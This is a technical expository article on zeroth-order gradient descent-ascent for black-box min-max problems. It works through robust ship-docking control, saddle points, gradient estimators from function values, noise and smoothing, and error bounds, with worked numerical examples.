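# Zeroth-order gradient descent-ascent for black-box min-max problems

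## Black-box min-max problems and gradient descent-ascent

In a min-max problem, the goal is to minimize a function f(x, y) over one set of variables, x, and maximize it over another, y. Such problems arise in game theory, control engineering and robust design, where y stands for conditions that the designer cannot choose. In a black-box problem, the solver can evaluate f at any point but has no access to its formula or gradient. Zeroth-order gradient descent-ascent is a family of methods for this case. These methods estimate the gradients from function values alone, then update x to decrease f and y to increase it. Function values are called "zeroth-order" information, and gradients "first-order" information.

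### Designing for the worst wind

Training a controller to steer a ship to its berth would be costly and unsafe on a real ship, so engineers tune it in a simulator. In *Saddle Point Optimization with Approximate Minimization Oracle and its Application*, Akimoto, Miyauchi and Maki (2021) point out that the controller that does best in the simulator may run the real ship into the berth. The coefficients in the ship's equations of motion come from towing-tank tests and regressions and may be wrong, and the weather on the day may differ from the model's.

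*Covariance Matrix Adaptation Evolutionary Strategy with Worst-Case Ranking Approximation for Min–Max Optimization* (Miyagi, Miyauchi and colleagues, 2023) treats the task as a min-max problem. The controller is a small neural network whose 99 adjustable parameters form x. In the simplest version, y holds the wind's direction and its speed, up to 0.5 metres per second. One run of the simulator covers 200 seconds of manoeuvring and returns a single number f(x, y), which is the distance between the ship's final state and the target state, plus a penalty of more than 10 if the ship hits the berth. Each run is one function evaluation, or query, and the number of evaluations is the natural measure of computational effort.

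The problem is then

min over x in X of max over y in Y of f(x, y),

where X and Y are the allowed ranges. The inner maximum defines the worst-case function

F(x) = max over y in Y of f(x, y),

and a y that attains it is a worst case for that x. Minimising F buys a guarantee: as long as the real wind lies somewhere in Y, the controller's real cost cannot exceed F(x), provided the simulator is otherwise right. A controller tuned to one estimated wind has no such bound, and in these simulations one tuned for still air often hit the berth in a wind of 0.5 metres per second.

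If each controller is tested against a fixed list of winds, the answer depends heavily on the list, and a controller that copes with every listed wind may fail in one between them. Miyagi and colleagues therefore don't use a list, but then computing even a single value of F requires a search over y. Gradient descent-ascent avoids this inner search by updating x and y together to look for a saddle point.

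### Saddle points and minimisers of F

A min-max saddle point is a pair (x\*, y\*) at which neither variable can improve its own objective by moving alone:

f(x\*, y) ≤ f(x\*, y\*) ≤ f(x, y\*) for every x in X and y in Y.

Game theorists call the same pair a Nash equilibrium. If the inequalities hold only for x near x\* and y near y\*, the saddle point is local.

A global saddle point (x\*, y\*) solves the robust-design problem. For any x, F(x) ≥ f(x, y\*) ≥ f(x\*, y\*) = F(x\*), so x\* minimises F. However, a saddle point may not exist. Lin, Jin and Jordan (2024), in *Two-Timescale Gradient Descent Ascent Algorithms for Nonconvex Minimax Optimization*, recount the classical results. Von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 covers bilinear games over probability vectors, and Sion extended it in 1958 to functions that are convex in x and concave in y. Under the conditions of these theorems, min-max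 equals max-min.

Outside that class the minimiser of F need not belong to any saddle point. Take

f(x, y) = x²/2 + xy + y²/2, with y between −1 and 1,

a one-variable form of a test function from Miyagi and colleagues. Since f = (x + y)²/2, the worst y always sits at the end of the range on the same side as x, and F(x) = (|x| + 1)²/2. The minimum of F is 1/2, at x = 0, where y = 1 and y = −1 are equally bad. Now hold y at 1. The function becomes (x + 1)²/2, which falls as x moves from 0 towards −1. With y held at −1 it falls as x moves the other way. So x = 0 is not the best reply to either of its own worst cases, and neither pair is even a local saddle point. This function has no saddle point at all. If y has to commit first, x can cancel it exactly by choosing x = −y, so max-min is 0 while min-max is 1/2.

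Miyagi and colleagues expect docking to have the same structure, with the best compromise optimal for neither an onshore nor an offshore wind. The best controller for an onshore wind keeps the ship away from the berth, which leaves it far from its target if the wind blows offshore. If the controller is instead optimized for an offshore wind, it brings the ship in close, and an onshore wind then pushes the ship into the berth.

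Akimoto and colleagues note that the x-part of a local saddle point need not be even a local minimiser of F, because a y outside the neighbourhood may give a higher objective value than the local one. A method can therefore converge to a local saddle point without solving the robust problem.

### The two forms of gradient descent-ascent

Suppose for the moment that gradients are available. Write ∇_x f for the gradient of f in x and ∇_y f for the gradient in y, and let α and β be positive step sizes. Gradient descent-ascent (GDA) turns the current point (x, y) into a new point (x′, y′). In the simultaneous form both gradients come from the current point:

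x′ = x − α ∇_x f(x, y)

y′ = y + β ∇_y f(x, y)

In the alternating form x moves first, and y responds to where x has gone:

x′ = x − α ∇_x f(x, y)

y′ = y + β ∇_y f(x′, y)

If the allowed ranges have boundaries, each update ends with a projection, which replaces a point outside the range with the nearest point inside it. *Fundamental Benefit of Alternating Updates in Minimax Optimization* (Lee, Cho and Yun, 2024) traces gradient descent-ascent to a 1972 paper by Dem'yanov and Pevnyi. Both forms have zeroth-order versions, which replace the two gradients with estimates. *Zeroth-Order Algorithms for Nonconvex Minimax Problems with Improved Complexities* (Wang, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) analyses the simultaneous form, and *Min-Max Optimization without Gradients* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2020) analyses the alternating form.

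Danskin's theorem explains why such steps can reduce the worst case. If f is smooth and x has a single worst-case y, then the gradient of F at x equals ∇_x f(x, y) at that y. So when y is exactly the worst case, the x-step is an ordinary gradient-descent step on F. But GDA updates x before y reaches the worst case, so the x-step may point in a direction that does not reduce F. Lin and colleagues address this by making α much smaller than β, so that the worst-case y changes slowly while GDA moves y toward it.

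### Assumptions, and what counts as a solution

Guarantees for GDA rest on two kinds of assumption about f. One limits how fast the gradient can change. The gradient is Lipschitz with constant L if

‖∇f(z) − ∇f(z′)‖ ≤ L ‖z − z′‖

for any two points z and z′, where z stands for x and y together. The other kind of assumption demands a minimum of curvature. The function is strongly concave in y, with constant τ > 0, if

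f(x, y′) ≤ f(x, y) + ⟨∇_y f(x, y), y′ − y⟩ − (τ/2) ‖y′ − y‖²

for all x, y and y′. In words, f lies below each of its tangents in y by at least a fixed parabola. Strong convexity in x is the mirror image, with f above its tangents. The condition number κ = L/τ compares the fastest change in the gradient with the guaranteed curvature in y. A large κ means a problem that is steep in some directions and nearly flat in others, and most evaluation counts grow with it.

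If f is strongly convex in x and strongly concave in y over the whole space ("strongly convex–concave" for short), exactly one saddle point exists, and solving the problem means finding it. One can measure progress by the distance to that point, or by the suboptimality error that Akimoto and colleagues use:

G(x, y) = max over v of f(x, v) − min over u of f(u, y).

This adds the most that changing y could increase f with x fixed to the most that changing x could decrease f with y fixed. It is zero only at a global saddle point. Convexity and concavity are enough to make the global problem tractable, even if neither is strong. According to *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2026), a solver with access to both f and its gradient can then reach accuracy ε with a number of queries polynomial in the dimension and in log(1/ε).

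Without convexity in x the global goal is out of reach in general. Bernasconi and colleagues give the short argument: let f(x, y) = g(x), with no dependence on y, and the min-max problem contains the minimisation of an arbitrary smooth g, for which no efficient method can locate the global minimum. The usual target is then an ε-stationary point, where some gradient has length at most ε. Papers differ on which gradient they mean:

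- **Stationarity of F**: ‖∇F(x)‖ ≤ ε. Wang and colleagues use this measure, in expectation, for nonconvex–strongly-concave problems, where each x has a unique worst case and F is differentiable.
- **Stationarity of f**: both ∇_x f and ∇_y f have length at most ε at the pair (x, y). Where the ranges have boundaries, Liu and colleagues replace the gradients by the length of a projected step divided by its step size.

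Strong concavity matters for the measure based on F because F may not be differentiable without it. For example, f(x, y) = xy with y between −1 and 1 is concave in y but not strongly concave. Here F(x) = |x|, which has no gradient at its minimum, x = 0.

These guarantees are also weaker than they may sound. For first-order GDA, *On Gradient Descent Ascent for Nonconvex-Concave Minimax Problems* (2019) stresses that the method is only guaranteed to visit an ε-stationary point of F at some iteration, which need not be the last. Bernasconi and colleagues prove that if f is neither convex in x nor concave in y, finding even an approximate stationary point can take exponentially many queries.

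### A two-variable example

Much of the behaviour of GDA already appears in a problem with one number on each side:

f(x, y) = (a/2)x² + bxy − (c/2)y², with a > 0 and c > 0.

The constant a is the curvature in x, c is the curvature in y, and b couples x and y. The function is strongly convex–concave for every b, and its only saddle point is (0, 0).

For a fixed x, the derivative in y is bx − cy, which vanishes at the best response y = (b/c)x. For a fixed y, the derivative in x is ax + by, which vanishes at x = −(b/a)y. Putting the worst-case y back into f gives

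F(x) = (a/2)x² + (b²/c)x² − (b²/(2c))x² = (a + b²/c)x²/2.

So F is a parabola with its minimum at the saddle point. Its curvature is a(1 + b²/(ac)), where a is the curvature that x has on its own. The ratio b²/(ac) is the interaction strength. It compares the coupling with the two curvatures and does not depend on the units of x or y.

The ratio also describes how x changes when the two variables alternate best responses. If y moves to its best response (b/c)x, and x then moves to its best response to that y, the new x is −b²/(ac) times the old one. Each round therefore brings x closer to the saddle point if the interaction strength is below 1, and moves it further away, on alternating sides, if the strength is above 1.

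GDA takes small steps towards these best responses instead of jumping to them, but the best responses also move, and they move fast when b is large. Take a = c = 1 and b = 10, start at x = 1 and y = 0, and make one simultaneous step of size 0.1. The best response is initially 0 for x and 10 for y, so the step takes x to 0.9 and y to 1. With y at 1, the best response for x becomes −10. It has moved by 10 while x moved by only 0.1, because any change in y shifts the best response for x by b/a times as much. Likewise, any change in x shifts the best response for y by b/c times as much. The steps must therefore be small when b is large. For a = c = 1, Akimoto (2021) shows in *Saddle Point Optimization with Approximate Minimization Oracle* that simultaneous GDA with equal step sizes converges only if they are below 2/(1 + b²).

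The condition number κ partly reflects this effect. With a = c = 1, the Lipschitz constant is √(1 + b²) and the strong-concavity constant is 1, so κ = √(1 + b²). In general, though, κ also depends on differences in curvature within x or within y. Lee and colleagues therefore define a separate condition number for the coupling, the Lipschitz constant of the cross-terms divided by the geometric mean of the two curvature constants. In the example this is |b|/√(ac), whose square is the interaction strength.

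### What the solver can observe

Black-box problems differ in whether the function values are exact or noisy. A deterministic simulator gives exact values, so the same controller in the same wind always gets the same score. In other problems f is an average over some random quantity, such as the choice of data in a training batch, and each evaluation returns a random value whose mean is f(x, y). Wang and colleagues treat both cases. They show that, given an ε-stationary point of F, a further search over y alone can find a matching y, and so an ε-stationary point of f. This search takes on the order of κd log(1/ε) evaluations with exact values, where d is the number of variables in y, and on the order of d/ε² with noisy values. For ε = 0.001, the logarithm is about 7 and 1/ε² is a million.

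Problems also differ in how much of f is hidden. In docking, f is a black box in both variables, since the simulator yields no derivatives with respect to the controller or the wind. Liu and colleagues call this the two-sided case. In their one-sided case, f is a black box only in x, and y can take true gradient steps. Their example is an attacker who looks for one small change to an image, x, that fools several classifiers at once, where y holds the weights on each classifier's loss in the objective. The attacker can only query the classifiers, so the gradient in x has to come from function values. But the attacker knows how the weights enter the objective, and can compute the gradient in y from the losses already observed.

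## Estimating both players' gradients from function values

In docking, the solver has to estimate both gradients from simulator runs. Write h for f as a function of one player's variables while the other player's stay fixed, so that h(x) = f(x, y) for the gradient in x. Let d be the number of variables in h, and g its gradient at the current point x. The estimate for y works the same way, with x fixed. If u is a direction and the smoothing radius μ is a small distance, then

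h(x + μu) − h(x) ≈ μ⟨g, u⟩,

so two function values give the slope of h along u. The available estimates differ in the directions they use and in how many slopes they combine.

### Differences along the coordinates

The most direct estimate takes one slope along each coordinate axis. With e_i for the unit vector along axis i, the forward difference is

ĝ_i = [h(x + μe_i) − h(x)]/μ, for i = 1, …, d.

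It takes d + 1 evaluations, because all coordinates share the value h(x). The central difference,

ĝ_i = [h(x + μe_i) − h(x − μe_i)]/(2μ),

takes 2d. For the 99 controller parameters in docking, one gradient costs 100 or 198 simulator runs.

These estimates involve no randomness, so with exact function values the error is all bias. It comes from the curvature of h. Let L be the Lipschitz constant of the gradient of h, and M that of its Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. Berahas, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *A Theoretical and Empirical Comparison of Gradient Approximations in Derivative-Free Optimization*, bound the error ‖ĝ − g‖ by √d Lμ/2 for forward differences and √d Mμ²/6 for central ones. With d = 99, L = M = 1 and μ = 0.01, the bounds are 0.05 and 0.00017. Central differences are more accurate because the second-order terms on the two sides of x cancel, which also makes the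 estimate exact when h is quadratic.

### Random directions

A solver that cannot afford d evaluations per step can use a few random directions instead. It draws q directions u_1, …, u_q independently and uniformly from the unit sphere, and averages:

ĝ = (1/q) Σ_i d · [h(x + μu_i) − h(x)]/μ · u_i.

This estimate takes q + 1 function evaluations, whatever d is. For small μ, each term is close to d⟨g, u⟩u, which points along u rather than g but equals g on average. The squared coordinates of a unit vector sum to 1, so each has mean 1/d, and products of different coordinates have mean zero. Hence ⟨g, u⟩u has mean g/d, and multiplying by d gives g. Liu and colleagues use this estimate for both players.

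Wang and colleagues draw each entry of u from a standard normal distribution instead. Each entry then has mean square 1, and the factor d drops out:

ĝ = (1/q) Σ_i [h(x + μu_i) − h(x)]/μ · u_i.

The estimate again takes q + 1 function evaluations. But a Gaussian vector has length about √d, so the same μ puts the test point about √d times as far away.

In simultaneous perturbation, which Spall developed in papers of 1987 and 1992, every entry of the direction v is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and

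ĝ_i = [h(x + μv) − h(x − μv)]/(2μv_i).

Each estimate takes two function evaluations in any dimension. Because each v_i is ±1, dividing by it is the same as multiplying by it, so this is also a random-direction estimate, with directions that point to the corners of a cube.

It is even possible to manage with a single evaluation:

ĝ = (d/μ) h(x + μu) u, with u from the unit sphere.

The missing term h(x)u has mean zero, so leaving it out does not change the mean of the estimate. In *Online convex optimization in the bandit setting*, Flaxman, Kalai and McMahan (2008) designed their version for functions that change after every evaluation. Their example is a company that divides its advertising budget among d channels each week and learns only that week's profit. A player whose opponent moves after every round is in the same position, since no two observations share the same y. The drawback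 is that the estimate can be large however small the gradient is. Its length is (d/μ)|h(x + μu)|, which is 9,900 when d = 99, μ = 0.01 and the function value is 1.

These ideas have separate histories. *Randomized gradient-free methods in convex optimization* (Gasnikov, Dvinskikh and colleagues, 2022) dates the first methods based on estimated gradients to Kiefer and Wolfowitz, about 70 years earlier. Random directions came from random search. *Randomized Derivative-Free Optimization of Noisy Convex Functions* (Chen and Wild, 2015) credits Matyas with one of the earliest such methods, which tries a Gaussian step from the current point and keeps it if the function value falls. Polyak improved on this by scaling the random direction by the measured slope, which is the Gaussian estimate above with q = 1. The survey *Derivative-free optimization methods* (2019) points to a similar method in Polyak's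 1987 textbook. Nesterov later revived the scheme and analysed it using a smoothed version of the function. Smoothing over a ball, which corresponds to directions drawn from the sphere, is older, and Gasnikov and colleagues trace it to Nemirovski, Ermoliev and Gupal in the 1970s. Flaxman and colleagues note that Granichin and Spall had independently proposed estimates similar to the one-point form.

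### The gradient of a smoothed function

For a fixed μ > 0, the mean of a random-direction estimate is not exactly g. It is the gradient of the smoothed function

h_μ(x) = E[h(x + μw)], with w uniform in the unit ball.

In other words, h_μ(x) is the average of h over a ball of radius μ around x. The claim is that

E[(d/μ) h(x + μu) u] = ∇h_μ(x), with u uniform on the unit sphere.

The proof in Flaxman and colleagues is short:

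1. Write the average as an integral. If V is the volume of the ball of radius μ, then h_μ(x) is 1/V times the integral of h(x + w) over all w in that ball.
2. Differentiate. When x moves, the ball moves with it, and the integral changes only through what enters and leaves at the surface. Its gradient is therefore the integral over the surface of h(x + w) times the outward unit vector w/‖w‖. In one dimension this is the familiar fact that the integral of h from x − μ to x + μ has derivative h(x + μ) − h(x − μ). In higher dimensions it follows from Stokes's theorem.
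3. Turn the surface integral back into an average. If A is the surface area, the integral equals A · E[h(x + μu)u], so ∇h_μ(x) = (A/V) E[h(x + μu)u]. For a ball of radius μ in d dimensions, A/V = d/μ.

Subtracting h(x) leaves the mean unchanged because E[u] = 0, so the forward two-point estimate is also unbiased for ∇h_μ(x). The symmetric version, which uses h(x + μu) and h(x − μu), is unbiased for ∇h_μ(x) too, because u and −u are equally likely. As estimates of ∇h(x), symmetric differences along random directions therefore have the same bias as forward ones, but a smaller variance. The same results hold for Gaussian directions if h_μ is defined as a Gaussian average instead of an average over the ball.

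The remaining bias is the gap between ∇h_μ(x) and g. For smooth h, ∇h_μ(x) is the average of ∇h over the ball, where ∇h differs from g by at most Lμ, so the bias is at most Lμ. If h is quadratic, its gradient is linear, so the deviations on opposite sides of x cancel and the bias is zero for every μ.

### The noise factor

Suppose that function values are exact and μ is small, so that an estimate from one direction is d⟨g, u⟩u. Since u has length 1, the squared length of the estimate is d²⟨g, u⟩². The mean of ⟨g, u⟩² is ‖g‖²/d, which makes the expected squared length d‖g‖². The mean of the estimate is g, so its expected squared error is (d − 1)‖g‖². Averaging over q independent directions divides this error by q and leaves the mean alone:

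E‖ĝ‖² = ‖g‖² + (d − 1)‖g‖²/q = s‖g‖², with s = 1 + (d − 1)/q.

For the 99 docking parameters, the noise factor s is 99 with one direction, 10.8 with ten and 1.99 with 99. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Just Forward Passes* (2023) derives the same factor, written as (d + q − 1)/q.

The table compares the estimates when function values are exact. The last column gives the expected squared distance of the estimate from its mean, for small μ.

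| Estimate | Evaluations | Bias at most | Squared error around the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinates, forward | d + 1 | √d Lμ/2 | 0 |
| Coordinates, central | 2d | √d Mμ²/6 | 0 |
| Sphere, forward | q + 1 | Lμ | (d − 1)‖g‖²/q |
| Gaussian, forward | q + 1 | √d Lμ | (d + 1)‖g‖²/q |
| Simultaneous perturbation, averaged over q directions | 2q | d^(3/2) Mμ²/6 | (d − 1)‖g‖²/q |
| One-point, averaged over q directions | q | Lμ | about d²h(x)²/(qμ²) |

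Gaussian directions give a slightly larger error than directions drawn from the sphere because their length varies. Ma and Huang (2025), in *Revisiting Zeroth-Order Optimization*, prove that, as μ tends to zero, the smallest possible error for one random direction whose entries are uncorrelated and have mean square 1 is (d − 1)‖g‖². Any such direction of fixed length attains this minimum, including a vector of random signs and a randomly chosen coordinate axis. A direction v for which ⟨g, v⟩² is always the same also attains it, but choosing v that way requires a rough estimate of g beforehand.

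Independent directions become wasteful as q approaches d, because they overlap. If the q directions are orthogonal, the factor falls from 1 + (d − 1)/q to d/q. At q = d the factor is 1, and the estimate is as good as coordinate differences. With d independent directions, the squared error is still nearly ‖g‖². Berahas and colleagues simulated Gaussian estimates for a linear function of 32 variables. With 128 directions, the error was less than half the length of the gradient only about half the time. This agrees with the formula for Gaussian directions, which gives a typical relative error of √(33/128), or 0.51.

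A large s forces small steps. In ordinary minimisation, a step of size α changes h on average by at most

−α‖g‖² + (α²L/2) s‖g‖²,

which is negative only for α < 2/(Ls). The largest step with guaranteed progress is thus s times smaller than with the exact gradient. This can be too pessimistic. The experiments in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Just Forward Passes* used q = 1 on models with up to 66 billion parameters, where a slowdown by a factor of d would have made training hopeless, and yet the method worked. The proposed explanation is that the loss curves strongly in only a few directions. If the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues is at most r times the largest one, the slowdown depends on r and not on d. Measuring r directly for such large models was too expensive, so the explanation rests on earlier studies of the curvature of neural networks.

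The error is proportional to ‖g‖ for any s, so the noise from the random directions goes to zero as the iterates approach a point where the gradient is zero.

The bound that Liu and colleagues use does not show this effect. It covers the case where h(x) is the mean of h(x; ξ) over a random ξ. The solver draws b samples of ξ and q directions, and uses the same samples at both points of every difference, at a cost of b(q + 1) evaluations. Then

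E‖ĝ − ∇h_μ(x)‖² ≤ 2η²/b + (4dη² + μ²L²d²)/q.

The term 2η²/b is the error from sampling ξ, and using more random directions does not reduce it. The term 4dη²/q comes from the random directions, and the term μ²L²d²/q comes from the curvature of h between the two points. If μ is at most 1/√d, the bound is of order 1/b + d/q, and both terms also appear in the convergence rate of the ZO-Min-Max algorithm.

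The bound requires independent samples and directions, and for every ξ, h(x; ξ) must have an L-Lipschitz gradient of length at most η. The two-variable example meets this limit on gradient length only if x and y have bounded ranges, since its gradient otherwise grows without limit. Because η is a worst case over all points, the bound is at least 4dη²/q even at a stationary point, where the error from random directions is close to zero if values are exact and μ is small.

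### Noisy function values and the choice of μ

With exact values, a smaller μ is always better. This changes once each evaluation has its own error. If every value is off by at most δ, the difference of two values is off by up to 2δ, and dividing by μ magnifies this to 2δ/μ. The slope along a unit direction then has an error of at most

Lμ/2 + 2δ/μ.

The two terms are equal at μ = 2√(δ/L), which minimises their sum and gives a bound of 2√(Lδ). For central differences, the bound is Mμ²/6 + δ/μ, which is smallest at μ = (3δ/M)^(1/3), where it is about M^(1/3) δ^(2/3). If δ = 10⁻⁶ and L = M = 1, forward differences work best at μ = 0.002, with an error of up to 0.002, and central differences work best at μ of about 0.014, with an error of up to about 0.0001. The choice of μ matters even for a deterministic simulator, because rounding in standard double-precision arithmetic causes errors of around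 10⁻¹⁶ in values near 1. With L = 1, a forward difference with μ much below 10⁻⁸ mostly measures rounding error.

If the errors are instead random and independent, with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the mean squared error of a forward slope is at most

L²μ²/4 + 2σ²/μ²,

and *Derivative-free optimization methods* gives the best radius as μ = (√8 σ/L)^(1/2). For σ = 0.01 and L = 1 this is 0.17, with a typical error of 0.12. At μ = 0.001 the typical error would be 14.

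An estimate from random directions on the sphere multiplies each slope by d, and its error with it. Adding the noise to the earlier formula gives, for forward differences with small μ,

E‖ĝ‖² ≈ s‖g‖² + 2d²σ²/(qμ²).

The second term does not shrink with the gradient. Near a saddle point it dominates, and a smaller μ makes it worse. For one Gaussian direction, Chen and Wild balance noise against curvature and arrive at

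μ = [8σ²d/(L²(d + 6)³)]^(1/4).

For large d, this radius is about √d times smaller than the radius for a unit direction, which compensates for the greater length of Gaussian directions.

Averaging many estimates reduces the noise but not the bias, so the best μ also depends on the number of function evaluations available. In *Minimax Oracle Call Complexity, Rounds and Admissible Noise in Zeroth-Order Optimization* (2026), Loginov, Dvinskikh and colleagues derive a radius for minimising strongly convex functions from T noisy evaluations. When the Hessian is Lipschitz, their radius is proportional to T^(−1/6), so it halves when T increases 64-fold.

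Some errors in the function values do not grow when the solver divides by μ. Loginov and colleagues also allow for a fixed systematic error that varies slowly with x. If its slope is at most m, it changes by at most mμ between the two test points, so it contributes at most m to the estimated slope for any μ. A simulator with slightly wrong coefficients can have an error of this kind. Random noise does not grow either if the solver can use the same ξ at both points, for example by rerunning a simulation with the same random seed. The difference h(x + μu; ξ) − h(x; ξ), including its noise, then shrinks in proportion to μ. This is why the bound of Liu and colleagues has no term with μ in the denominator.

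### Perturbing x and y separately or together

GDA needs a gradient estimate for each player. Liu et al. and Wang et al. both perturb x with y fixed, and y with x fixed. With q_x directions for x and q_y for y, simultaneous GDA takes q_x + q_y + 1 function evaluations per step, because the two estimates share the value f(x, y). Alternating GDA takes one more, because it estimates the gradient in y at the new point (x′, y).

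Perturbing x and y separately allows a different radius and number of directions for each player. In docking, x has 99 entries but y has only two, so forward differences for y need just two extra runs. The radius can also match each player's units, since a radius that suits a network parameter may be far too large for a wind speed. Wang and colleagues use q = 2(d + 6) Gaussian directions for a player with d variables, which keeps the factor 1 + (d + 1)/q below 1.5 for both players. If a variable's range is bounded, a test point may fall outside it. Flaxman and colleagues avoid this by keeping the iterates in a slightly smaller set.

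The solver can also perturb both players at once. It draws random sign vectors v_x and v_y, computes

D = [f(x + μv_x, y + μv_y) − f(x, y)]/μ,

and uses D v_x as the estimate for x and D v_y as the estimate for y. This takes two evaluations, where separate perturbations take at least three. But if g_x and g_y are the two gradients, then D ≈ ⟨g_x, v_x⟩ + ⟨g_y, v_y⟩ for small μ, and the estimate for x becomes

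ĝ_x ≈ ⟨g_x, v_x⟩v_x + ⟨g_y, v_y⟩v_x.

The second part is a cross term from the other player's gradient. Its mean is zero because v_x and v_y are independent, but it adds d_x‖g_y‖² to the expected squared length of ĝ_x, where d_x is the number of variables in x. The noise in ĝ_x therefore vanishes only when both g_x and g_y are zero.

Take the two-variable example with a = c = 1 and b = 10, at x = 1 and y = 0. The function value is 0.5, and the true gradients are g_x = 1 and g_y = 10. With μ = 0.1, separate forward differences use f(1.1, 0) = 0.605 and f(1, 0.1) = 1.495, which gives

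ĝ_x = (0.605 − 0.5)/0.1 = 1.05 and ĝ_y = (1.495 − 0.5)/0.1 = 9.95.

A joint perturbation has four equally likely outcomes:

| v_x | v_y | f at the test point | D | ĝ_x | ĝ_y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 1.7 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| +1 | −1 | −0.5 | −10 | −10 | 10 |
| −1 | +1 | 1.3 | 8 | −8 | 8 |
| −1 | −1 | −0.5 | −10 | 10 | 10 |

The averages are 1 and 10, as they should be, but no single estimate for x is close to 1, and half have the wrong sign. The estimates for y are much more accurate because the cross term from x is small.

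With many variables, joint and separate perturbation have almost the same total error. Suppose both players have d variables and the solver uses q test points per step. Joint perturbation uses all q for both players, while separate perturbation gives each player q/2. For small μ, the players' expected squared errors sum to (2d − 1)(‖g_x‖² + ‖g_y‖²)/q in the joint case and (2d − 2)(‖g_x‖² + ‖g_y‖²)/q in the separate case. However, joint perturbation shifts noise from the player with the larger gradient to the player with the smaller one.

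The coupling between x and y also adds an error to joint forward differences. In the example, D contains the term μb v_x v_y, so ĝ_x contains μb v_y. At the saddle point, where both gradients are zero, the joint estimate for x is still 1 or −1 when μ = 0.1, compared with 0.05 or −0.05 for a separate estimate. A symmetric joint difference, between f(x + μv_x, y + μv_y) and f(x − μv_x, y − μv_y), removes this term and also uses two evaluations. The cross term from g_y remains, so at x = 1 and y = 0 the estimate for x is 11 or −9.

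If function values are noisy, the coupling also affects the choice of μ. A separate forward difference in x involves only the curvature in x, which is 1 here. The curvature is 10 along the diagonal where x and y increase together. Under the rule μ = 2√(δ/L), the best step along that diagonal is about three times shorter than in x, and the error bound for the slope is about three times larger.

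## How closely the estimated steps follow first-order dynamics

Write z for the pair (x, y), and

V(z) = (−∇_x f(x, y), ∇_y f(x, y))

for the direction in which GDA moves. If both players use the step size α, a step of simultaneous GDA is z′ = z + αV(z). With estimated gradients, the step becomes

z′ = z + α[V(z) + b(z) + ζ],

where b(z) is the bias of the estimates at z and ζ is random noise with mean zero. The bias at a given point is always the same, whereas the noise partly cancels over many steps.

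### The smoothed game

With directions from the unit sphere, the average estimate is the gradient of a smoothed function. If the solver perturbs the players separately, each player has a smoothed function of its own:

f₁(x, y) = E[f(x + μ_x w, y)] and f₂(x, y) = E[f(x, y + μ_y w)],

with w uniform in the unit ball. The average step goes down f₁ in x and up f₂ in y, so it is a GDA step on a slightly altered game. Zeng, Lei and Ying (2026), in *Generalization Analysis of Biased Stochastic Gradient Methods for Minimax Problems*, prove that f₁ and f₂ are convex in x and concave in y whenever f is.

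In general, no single function has both of these gradients. Take f = x³y, where x and y are scalars. Averaging x² over an interval of radius μ_x adds μ_x²/3, so ∇_x f₁ = (3x² + μ_x²)y, while ∇_y f₂ = x³. If both were gradients of one function, differentiating the first in y and the second in x would give the same result, but the derivatives are 3x² + μ_x² and 3x². The mismatch disappears if the solver draws one direction for both players from a sphere in the joint space. The average estimates are then the gradients of f averaged over a ball in x and y together.

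The gradients of a quadratic game are linear, so smoothing leaves them unchanged and the average step is exactly the GDA step for every μ. Because V is linear, the average position after any number of steps is also exactly the GDA position.

If the gradients are not linear, smoothing can move the saddle point. The function

f(x, y) = eˣ − x + xy − y²/2

has its saddle point at (0, 0). Averaging over an interval of radius μ multiplies eˣ by about 1 + μ²/6. Setting the smoothed gradients to zero then gives a saddle point near x = y = −μ²/12. It moves by about 0.0008 for μ = 0.1, and by about 0.08 for μ = 1.

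### A bound over a fixed time

When α is small, GDA closely follows the differential equation

dZ/dt = V(Z),

with each step counting as a time α. Suppose that V has Lipschitz constant L and length at most B, that the bias is at most b̄, and that E‖ζ‖² ≤ ν². Start the zeroth-order method and the differential equation at the same point, and run them for N steps, or a time T = Nα. Three sources of error separate them:

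1. **Step size.** During one step, V changes along the trajectory by at most LBα. A straight step therefore misses the curved trajectory by at most LBα²/2, which adds up to LBTα/2 over N steps.
2. **Smoothing.** The bias contributes at most αb̄ per step, or b̄T in all. If both players use the radius μ, then b̄ is at most √2 Lμ.
3. **Noise.** The noise in different steps is uncorrelated, so the mean squares add up to α²Nν² = αTν². The accumulated noise thus has a typical size of at most ν√(αT). Doob's inequality, a standard result for such sums, shows that its expected peak during the run is at most 2ν√(αT).

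Early errors can also grow. If the two points are a distance e apart, V differs between them by up to Le, so one step can multiply the distance by up to 1 + αL. Over N steps the factor is at most (1 + αL)^N ≤ e^(LT). Together,

expected largest distance ≤ e^(LT) · [LBTα/2 + b̄T + 2ν√(αT)].

The first term drops out if the estimated steps are compared with GDA itself instead of the differential equation. A smaller α reduces the noise term, but reducing the bias term requires a smaller μ. With exact values and small μ, ν² is at most (s − 1)B², where s is the noise factor.

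A larger version of the two-variable example shows these effects. Let x and y have 100 entries each, and let f be the sum of x_i²/2 + 10x_i y_i − y_i²/2 over the 100 pairs. With ten directions per player, s = 10.9. For exact values and small μ, the definition of s gives

E‖z′‖² = (1 − 2α + 101sα²)‖z‖²,

and GDA follows the same formula with s = 1. The table shows both methods after a time T = 1, from a start at distance 1 from the saddle point. The differential equation ends at distance 0.37. "Typical" means root-mean-square.

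| Step size α | Steps | GDA, distance to saddle | Zeroth-order GDA, typical distance to saddle | Typical distance between the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 500 | 0.41 | 1.11 | 1.03 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 0.39 | 0.64 | 0.51 |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.12 |

At α = 0.002, GDA converges, while the zeroth-order method drifts away from the saddle point. At α = 0.0001, the two methods stay close, but the number of steps is 20 times larger.

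The bound is far too loose here. For α = 0.0001, it limits the distance between the two methods to about 15,000, but the typical distance is 0.12. The bound is so large mainly because of the factor e^(LT), which is about 23,000 for L = √101. Nearly all of L comes from the coupling between x and y, which in this game only makes trajectories rotate around the saddle point. The distance between two trajectories actually shrinks like e^(−t).

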